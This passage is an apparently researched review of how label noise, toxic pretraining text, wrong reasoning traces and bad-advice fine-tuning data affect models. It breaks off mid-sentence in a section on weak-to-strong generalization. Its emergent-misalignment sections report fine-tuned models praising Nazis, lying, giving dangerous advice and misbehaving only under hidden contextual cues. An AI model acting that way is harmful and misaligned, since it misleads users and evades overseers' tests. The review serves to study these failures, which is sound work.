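Three studies of label noise and robustness seem to contradict one another. In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that wrong labels can help adversarial training. Adversarial training searches for the small change to each training picture that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the altered picture its original label. It often leads to robust overfitting, in which the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training pictures but starts getting worse at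 resisting attacks on new ones. Zhang and colleagues injected random wrong labels, redrew them on every pass through the data, and raised their share when robust overfitting began. This greatly reduced the overfitting and improved several of the best existing methods.

*How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2021) reached the opposite conclusion about memorized errors. A network that memorizes them may classify ordinary new pictures well and still be easy to attack. Each memorized error creates a small region around one training picture where the network gives the wrong answer. Ordinary new pictures rarely fall into such a region, but an attacker can alter one so that it does.

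Suppose that 1 percent of training labels are wrong and that an attacker can move a new picture close to any of 100 training pictures. The chance that at least one of those 100 has a wrong label is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63 percent. A network that copied the label of the nearest training picture would be wrong on about 1 percent of ordinary pictures but vulnerable to attack on most of them. These numbers are only an illustration, because real pictures lie much further apart. But in experiments, Sanyal and colleagues found that label noise did make trained networks more vulnerable. They also found mislabelled pictures in standard datasets, and adversarially trained networks failed to fit some of them.

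Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied label noise at an earlier stage of training in *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*. They pretrained image models on data with added label errors, then adapted them to other tasks. Slight noise, up to 5 or 10 percent, improved results when the training and test data for the new task came from the same source. When the test data came from a different source, noise in pretraining always made results worse.

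| Study | Wrong labels | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Redrawn on every pass | Resistance to attacks | Better |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Fixed and memorized | Resistance to attacks | Worse |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Fixed, in pretraining only | Accuracy, same source | Better if slight |
| Chen, Wang and colleagues | Fixed, in pretraining only | Accuracy, different source | Worse |

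The difference between resampled and fixed noise fits the first two rows well. A label that changes on every pass gives the network no stable error to memorize, so no lasting region of wrong answers forms around the image, as it does once a network has fitted a fixed error. But the studies also differ in training method. Zhang and colleagues used adversarial training throughout, while Sanyal and colleagues found the damage mainly in ordinarily trained networks. Separating the two explanations would require training the same network by the same method with equal flip rates, with the flips fixed in one run and redrawn on every pass in the other, and then attacking both.

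The third row is an exception, since fixed errors improved accuracy there. This is likely because adaptation replaces the part of the model that learned the wrong labels. The new task uses the learned features but has its own, clean labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute both the gain and the loss to a change in these features. Redrawing therefore probably matters most when a model is used with the labels it was trained on. When only the features carry over, the results depend on how much the new data differ from the old.

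### Errors in the test sets

All of these comparisons rely on test labels, which also contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's high-confidence predictions, and human reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged labels as errors. Across the ten sets, an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, and in ImageNet's validation set at least 6 percent were.

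Such errors can reverse a ranking if one model has learned to repeat them. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 pictures in a test have wrong labels. Model A gets 850 of the other 940 right and reproduces 40 of the wrong labels, while Model B gets 845 right and reproduces 20. By the recorded labels, A wins by 890 to 865. If A gives the true answer for 10 of the 60 mislabelled pictures and B for 35, then B wins by 880 to 860 with corrected labels.

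Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. Larger networks were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, and smaller ones did better on the examples whose labels had been corrected. At ImageNet's actual error rate, the larger ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 on corrected labels, but ResNet-18 would do better if the share of mislabelled pictures were about six percentage points higher.

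Newer audits have found similar problems in tests for language models. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5 percent contain an error. They found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up parts of fifteen benchmarks and found that leading models of the time still made real mistakes on simple tasks. Label errors had helped to hide these mistakes.

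A faulty question doesn't affect a comparison if both models lose the point on it. But noisy instructions raised MMLU scores by at most 1.4 points, much less than the estimated share of faulty questions, and none of the tests of those models used corrected answers.

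## Random, toxic and incorrect text in language-model training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, so a flawed passage acts as both input and label. Developers therefore filter out garbled pages and abusive forums, and in later training they discard worked solutions that end in a wrong answer. Researchers have recently tried training models on each of these kinds of text. In some cases the flawed text did almost no harm, and in others the model ended up better, though a careful comparison is often needed to tell whether the flaw itself helped.

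### Random tokens

Web crawlers pick up some gibberish, for example when a program decodes a page with the wrong character set. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues imitated this by adding random tokens to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 8 billion tokens. They drew the random tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,256, except that they made about a hundred more frequent, as in real gibberish. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on each mixture, with 0, 1, 5 or 20 percent noise.

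The noise barely raised the loss on clean text: by 0.2 percent with 5 percent noise and by about 1 percent with 20 percent noise. The gap was partly due to the noisy runs using some of their training steps on gibberish, and it was smaller when runs were compared after equal numbers of steps on clean text.

The main reason is that random text doesn't contradict real text. A flipped label attaches a wrong answer to an input like those the model will meet again. A random token follows other random tokens, and such a context almost never occurs in real writing. If no context occurs in both kinds of text and $\alpha$ is the share of noise, the training loss splits into two parts:

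$$L_{\text{mix}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{noise}}$$

The model can lower each part without raising the other, as long as it has the capacity for both. Let $p_c$ and $p_n$ be the typical probabilities that it gives to the next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that giving up a small amount $\epsilon$ of $p_c$ raises $p_n$ by only $\epsilon/k$. This trade lowers the training loss only if

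$$\frac{\alpha}{k\,p_n}>\frac{1-\alpha}{p_c}$$

When $k$ is large, a small share of noise doesn't change the best model. Ru and colleagues estimated $k$ from their trained models and found it far above 1. Their proof covers the best possible model but not the training process, and its assumption can't hold for the first token or two of a passage, because those could begin either clean text or noise. They suggest that the same argument explains why a model can learn English and French together with little loss in either.

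GPT-2 was too small to memorize this noise, even though each run repeated the same noise at least 20 times, which would encourage memorization in a classifier. A uniformly random token carries 15.6 bits, so storing the 2 billion random tokens in the noisiest mixture would take about 250 bits per parameter. The loss on the noise fell very slowly throughout training.

Ru and colleagues also tried 5 percent of a more predictable noise, drawn from a narrow range of token numbers. As their theory predicts, it raised the loss on clean text even less than the original noise did. But when they froze the models and trained linear classifiers on the models' features, the model trained with predictable noise averaged 69.8 percent on four text-classification tasks, compared with 71.2 for the clean model and 71.1 to 71.3 for the models with the original noise. The gap disappeared when they used a small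 neural network as the classifier. Loss on clean text therefore doesn't fully show how noise affects a model's features.

The one apparent benefit was on text from other sources, arXiv and Wikipedia, where the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the clean model. Ru and colleagues take this as a sign that noise may improve robustness to a change of source. But they trained only one model per setting, because each took about 70 hours on eight GPUs, so the difference could come from the random seed. The noisy models had also made fewer passes over OpenWebText (about 20 instead of 25 at the highest noise level) and may have been less specialized in it. Several runs per setting, plus a clean model stopped after as many clean tokens as the noisy models were trained on, would separate these explanations.

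### Toxic text and steering

Unlike gibberish, abusive text contains information, and a model trained on it learns what insults look like. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether learning this makes toxicity easier to suppress after pretraining.

Their reasoning starts from the way that networks seem to represent concepts, as directions in the space of their internal activations. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other:

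$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the harmless one. With an overlap of 0.1, the side effect is much smaller.

The first test of the idea used a tiny transformer with only four dimensions to represent twelve features. The features were short repeating sequences from three random generators, one of which supplied less training data than the others. Even if twelve directions were spread as evenly as possible in four dimensions, their entanglement would be at least 0.43. The well-represented features had an entanglement of about 0.8. The rare features were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that level as their share of the data grew.

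For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a constant amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, plus varying amounts of text from the anonymous forum 4chan. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 percent of the total in steps of 5 points, and they trained two models on each mixture. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent when the 4chan share was 20 percent, then fell to 31.4 percent when it was 25 percent.

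To measure how well the models represented toxicity, the researchers trained probes, which are linear classifiers that read a model's activations. Each probe used one attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, to classify statements as toxic or harmless. On average, the probes were about one point more accurate on the model with 25 percent 4chan text than on the clean one. The more relevant difference was that the model with 4chan text had more heads whose probes were very accurate.

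The steering method, inference-time intervention, doesn't change the model's weights. While the model writes, the method shifts the activations of those 30 heads away from the toxic direction by an amount the user sets. Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections designed to test for toxic output, and an automatic service rated the responses from 0 to 100.

Without steering, the models became steadily more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 20 percent. With steering, toxicity fell until the share reached 10 percent and then rose, but it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The table compares the clean model with the 10 percent model. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much steering damages the model's general ability.

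| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

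Comparing the models at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage, because strong steering also damages it more. At a loss of 3.23, the probability it typically gives to the correct next token is only about half of what it was without steering. Comparing the models at similar losses is fairer. The 4chan model still has a clear advantage on the ToxiGen prompts, where weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage. On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage nearly disappears, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88.

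Li and colleagues found a similar result without steering when they fine-tuned the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity after DPO was 29.7 for the clean model and 13.0 for the one with 10 percent 4chan text, with almost equal losses. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples gave a much smaller advantage, 28.0 against 25.8. They also tested the models against an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the other, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

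The 4chan text is an accurate sample of how some people write, so calling it an error is a stretch. It seems to help by showing the model what toxicity is. But the 4chan models were also trained on more text in total and on a forum's informal style, and either might contribute to the benefit. Adding the same amount of polite forum text instead would test for this. Another useful comparison would add the same toxic text with a label before each passage, since the model might then learn the concept without becoming more toxic by default.

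### Filters that remove knowledge

Li and colleagues present their result as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. They also cite an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that toxicity filters made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most domains. Both findings are about tone and don't carry over to filters that remove dangerous knowledge.

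In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities and resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. However, they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt.

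Steering works only if the model learns to represent toxicity clearly during pretraining, while the biology filter works only if the model never learns the material. The two methods also differ in what happens when someone tampers with the model. Anyone who has the weights of the 4chan model can switch the steering off and get a model that is more toxic than the clean one. A developer who controls access to the model may accept that risk for rude language, which is easy to find anyway. The risk is more serious for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, because knowledge that is easy to suppress by steering is also easy to restore.

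### Solutions with wrong answers

Developers often teach models to reason by fine-tuning them on worked solutions, known as reasoning traces, and usually keep only those with the correct final answer. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained on the rejected ones instead. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from Gemma-2-27B, then fine-tuned smaller models on human-written solutions, generated solutions with correct final answers, or generated solutions with wrong ones. They tested the models on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP (short programs) and Countdown (reaching a target number from a few given numbers). The table shows accuracy in percent.

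| Model and test | Four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Countdown | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
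| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |

Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers beat fine-tuning on human-written ones in every row that has both. The human solutions are a weak baseline, though, because fine-tuning on them was rarely better than putting four examples in the original model's prompt. The scores are also the best that each model reached on the test set at any point in training. Using the best score changes the outcome for Llama on MATH, where the average score was 15 percent with wrong answers and 17 percent with human solutions.

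Training on generated solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as training on those with right answers on GSM8K, but worse on most of the other tests. The gap was largest on Countdown, where an answer must hit the target exactly and a solution that misses it may contain little worth copying.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim in *Learning from Mistakes* that training on wrong solutions can work better than training on right ones. They sampled solutions from Qwen3-8B and fine-tuned five other models for 20 passes, comparing solutions with right final answers to an equal number with wrong ones. These are the average scores after training on mathematics problems. The general tests are MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks of BBH.

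| Model | Mathematics, right | Mathematics, wrong | General, before training | General, right | General, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Training on either kind of solution gave about the same mathematics scores on average. On the general tests, every model scored 10 to 15 points higher after training on wrong solutions, a gap far too large to be chance. In the reverse experiment, with training on MMLU questions and tests on mathematics, the advantage averaged only 2 points, and the two largest models showed none.

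### How wrong were the wrong solutions?

Tian and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the errors in their rejected solutions. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 rejections in mathematics (71 percent) to grading errors, either a wrong reference answer or the program's failure to recognize a correct one. Such failures are common, and Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* that rule-based checkers can reject an answer that is equivalent to the reference. Gemini may also have made errors, but if its classifications are roughly right, most of the rejected mathematics solutions were correct.

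Grading faults accounted for only 23 percent of the rejected MMLU solutions, and nearly half of the solutions had logical errors. So the dataset with few real mistakes gave a much larger benefit than the one with many, the opposite of what we would expect if the mistakes themselves helped.

Even a solution with a real mistake may be mostly sound. In one example from Tian and colleagues, a model has to find a car's average speed from a graph. It reads each grid line as 40 miles instead of 20, then correctly divides the distance by the time and gets 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A checker marks the whole solution wrong, but a model that trains on it learns from every token, and nearly all of the steps are valid given the misreading. The flip rate per step is therefore far lower than the 100 percent we get by counting final answers.

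A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions by Gemma-2-27B with right answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of those with right answers had seriously flawed reasoning, and six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. One problem was to count the ways a student can choose four courses under certain rules. In the solution with the right answer, the model counts the same case three times and gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 by luck. In the one with the wrong answer, it splits the cases correctly but miscounts two of them and gets 15. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the final answer is a poor way to sort good reasoning from bad.

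### Valid steps, familiar wording or slower overfitting

The valid steps in wrong solutions can explain why a model learns from them, but not why it learns more from them than from correct human solutions. Chandra and colleagues attribute this advantage to wording. Generated text resembles what the smaller model would write itself, so training has to change the model less. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and 0.58 on generated ones with wrong answers.

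To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17 to 20 percent for Gemma-2-2B and from 30 to 37 percent for the larger Gemma-2-9B, which did even better with the paraphrases than with generated solutions that had right answers. This is good evidence that something other than correctness had made the human solutions less effective for training. It is less clear that the cause was familiarity, because paraphrasing lowered perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, only from 4.00 to 3.87. In their example, the paraphrase also adds a final line that states the answer in the format the prompt requests, which may have made answers easier to grade.

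Familiar wording alone is not enough. Chandra and colleagues also had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were wrong throughout. One multiplies by the square root of 24 and divides by a cube root to find how many lemons are needed for 4 gallons of lemonade. They trained Gemma-2-2B on a mix of these and generated solutions with correct answers.

| Training solutions | Loss at start | Accuracy on MATH |
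|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.86 | 17% |
| Generated, right answers | 0.57 | 23% |
| Generated, wrong answers | 0.58 | 19% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 0.55 | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 0.58 | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 0.59 | 8% |

All the generated sets were about equally familiar to the model, yet accuracy fell with every increase in the share of nonsense. When all the solutions were flawed, the model scored below the 12 percent it had reached before any training. Gemma-2-2B's own wrong solutions should also be at least as familiar to it as any other text, but training on them gave 15 percent accuracy, less than training on human solutions. The type of mistake also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer's finding that language models tolerate many isolated slips in their training solutions but few logical errors that make all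 the later steps wrong.

Familiarity can't explain the results of Tian and colleagues either, because the same model wrote both the right and wrong solutions. They propose that wrong solutions are more varied and so slow overfitting. The training loss did fall more gradually on wrong solutions. Models trained on them were also less certain of the next token while reasoning and more often wrote words such as "wait" and "maybe".

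Their intermediate results fit this account only partly. If overfitting to right solutions caused the gap, the general scores of those models should rise early and then decline. This is how Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B scored on MMLU-Pro after training on mathematics:

| Model and solutions | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right | 26.6 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
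| 7B, wrong | 26.6 | 44.0 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| 32B, right | 39.8 | 46.8 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| 32B, wrong | 39.8 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 73.5 |

After five passes, the two models trained on right solutions were already 14 and 21 points behind their counterparts trained on wrong solutions, and both scored higher at the end of training than at that point. The 7B model's MMLU score fell from 64.1 percent after 10 passes to 61.0 after 20, but that 3.1-point drop is much smaller than the 12 points by which it finished behind its counterpart. If overfitting did harm these models, most of the harm must therefore have happened very early.

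Another possibility is that the general tests partly measure whether a model states its answer in a form that the grading program can read. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5 percent on MMLU but only 0.5 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among up to ten options would give about 10 percent, so it must have failed to give readable answers. If the mathematics solutions that a program rejected stated their answers in more varied forms, training on them might have kept the models more flexible about format. Llama's MMLU score fits this idea, since it dropped to 42.0 percent after training on right solutions but only to 62.1 percent after training on wrong ones. Tian and colleagues matched the two sets in size but do not report matching them by problem, so the wrong solutions may also have come from harder problems.

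Training on a mixture of the two sets gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 65.6 percent on the general tests, almost as high as training on wrong solutions alone. Tian and colleagues raised this to 67.3 percent by giving more weight to examples whose loss had fallen least since the previous pass. Early in training, these were mostly solutions marked wrong. If most of them were correct, the method was partly recovering good data that the grader had rejected.

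A cleaner experiment would start with solutions that contain one confirmed mistake and make a second version that corrects only that mistake and its consequences. Both versions would have the same problems, the same author and nearly the same wording. If models trained on the corrected version did just as well or better, the benefit came from the text around the mistakes. If models trained on the uncorrected version did better, that would be the first good evidence that wrong steps help a model reason. The test would provide little evidence about text that is wrong in the same way every time, such as consistently harmful advice, or about reinforcement learning with wrong reference answers, where the model never copies the wrong text.

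## Consistently wrong examples in alignment data

Solutions that reach a wrong answer usually go wrong in different ways, and most of their steps may be sound. Fine-tuning data can also contain consistent errors, as when every answer in a dataset gives bad advice. A language model can learn such a pattern as a rule and may apply it far beyond the data's subject.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a response that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses gave no warning. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional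 misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, and the original tests found no such effect, so the context of the flawed code matters as well as the code itself.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to eight kinds of advice, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each kind, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions, then separately wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot.

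The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and asked the resulting models 44 questions designed to bring out misbehaviour. A grading model counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, while every set of wrong answers caused substantial misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

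Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because the grader treated absurd or satirical responses as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such responses. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who reviews data by eye, because the errors that are hardest to notice do at least as much harm as obvious ones.

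GPT-4o became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on wrong answers whether or not it had first been through safety training. The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. This training gave the model only numerical rewards, so it had no malicious text to copy.

### Why a shared error spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of characters, some of them malicious. Making a malicious character more active raises the probability of bad advice in general, so it lowers the loss on thousands of wrong answers at once. But it also brings out the character's other behaviour in response to unrelated questions.

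A consistent error acts like the shared signal in Huang and colleagues' patch model, which every example strengthens. Unrelated errors move the parameters in different directions, so much of their effect cancels out.

Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many features, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on wrong answers. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misalignment, and kept the ten with the strongest effect. The top feature responds mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features respond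 to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

These interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the misbehaviour, but a single evil persona is too simple an explanation. Adding the toxic feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, and none of the ten features reproduced the full mix of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

### Good data can hide the effect of bad data

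Real datasets rarely consist entirely of bad examples, so Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and wrong answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75 percent of the code was insecure. With 5 percent bad examples, the models scored zero on the misalignment questions, but the toxic feature was already clearly more active than before.

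Dubiński and colleagues showed that ordinary test questions can miss misalignment that appears in specific contexts. They fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the general questions, and its score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, did not fall. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time when asked how to make money quickly "in the maritime industry", and 8.7 percent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

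They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the model the same questions twice, once without further instructions and once with a system prompt that told it to format its answer as a Python string. The numbers are shares of misaligned answers.

| Model | No system prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
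|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the coding prompt, some misalignment remained even when only 5 percent of the training data was insecure code. For GPT-4o, increasing the share from 20 to 90 percent raised misalignment by less than three points.

The models seem to have learned from the good examples when to misbehave. That would also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code and found mild misalignment on general questions at 75 percent. Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with conversation and found almost none at 90 percent. Conversation looks nothing like a coding task, so a model can easily learn separate behaviour for each. Secure and insecure code answer the same kind of request, so the model has no such cue. The studies also used different graders,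 so this explanation needs a direct test.

Training on good data afterwards has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment from insecure code to 0.1 percent, and the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 percent. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models could still misbehave in response to coding cues after training on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

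Another remedy, inoculation prompting, makes the bad behaviour acceptable by adding a statement to the training prompts, such as one saying that cheating is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that prompts resembling the added statement brought the misalignment back, even when they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

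### Some bad examples matter more than others

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each example contributes to misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on three of the bad-advice datasets from OpenAI's study. If $\phi$ measures how misaligned the model's responses are, the estimated influence of training example $m$ is

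$$-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$$

where $\ell_m$ is the loss on that example and $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss. Training on the example moves the parameters against the gradient $\nabla\ell_m$, and the formula estimates how much that move raises $\phi$. Simply comparing the directions of the two gradients worked almost as well.

They tested the estimates by removing a fifth of the career advice and retraining, with twelve runs for each condition.

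| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

WildGuard, a standard filter for harmful content, was less useful here, since removing the 20 percent of examples it rated most harmful barely changed the result. The most influential examples also differed between models, and the influence scores worked best on the model that produced them.

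Training on a random 5 percent of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full dataset. In OpenAI's experiment, about 300 wrong answers mixed with 5,700 correct ones produced no visible misalignment. The models and topics differ, but the contrast suggests that the number of bad examples matters less than whether the training data also contains good ones.

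A small overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. The few errors may all fall on one kind of input, as with the mislabelled low-contrast dogs. If every answer on one topic is wrong, as with the poisonous fish recipes, the model has no evidence against the error there, however many good answers it sees on other topics.

### A strong model with a weak teacher

Under other conditions, a model can learn from flawed labels and become better than whoever produced them. This is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a model of people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger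 model on correct labels, which gave the ceiling. The share of the gap that the student closes is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

In one of their image experiments, the teacher's accuracy was 56.6 percent, the student's was 64.2 percent, and the ceiling was 74.9 percent, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42 percent.

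With models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students with the weakest teachers recovered almost none of it. On the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent. Burns and colleagues then added a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

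They also tested directly whether the pattern of the teacher's errors matters, by training simple classifiers on a language model's internal features. When the teacher used only some of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's errors exactly and improved little on the teacher. When the labels were equally accurate but had random errors, students were far more accurate than the labels.

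In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence with the teacher's answer to every prompt. This made copying the teacher trivial, and the average PGR fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. With the extra loss term, it reached only about 5 percent, compared with about 80 percent on the original tasks. They warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistakes, which would make the problem harder than in their main experiments.

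### How a student can correct its teacher

Theoretical work in 2025 proved that this improvement can happen in several ways. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies inputs that contain easy features, hard features or both. The weak teacher can learn only the easy features, so it guesses when an input has only hard ones. When an input has both, the teacher uses the easy feature to label it correctly, and the student can learn the hard feature from that label.

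In their simulation, 30 percent of the inputs had only hard features and another 30 percent had both kinds. The teacher mislabeled about half of the first group and almost none of the second. So about three quarters of the inputs with a hard feature had correct labels, although the teacher could not use that feature. With 2,000 training examples, the student beat the teacher's accuracy of 85.1 percent. With 75 examples it did not, because it memorized the background noise.

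Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A teacher whose penalty is too small passes on some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, a student with the same type of penalty can't outperform it. A student with a different type of penalty can outperform even a perfectly tuned teacher if that penalty suits the task better. In a third, nonlinear model, the student learns the easy part of a task from the teacher and has already learned the hard part in pretraining.

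*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in some of these models, a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data increases, even when the teacher's error does not fall.

### Why students inherit systematic errors

A calculation by Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, shows which errors a student inherits. Take a student that learns the closest match to its labels among all the functions it can represent, and measure error by the mean squared difference from the truth. The teacher's error splits into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student can represent and a part $e_{\perp}$ that it can't. If $A$ is the error that would remain after training on perfect labels, then

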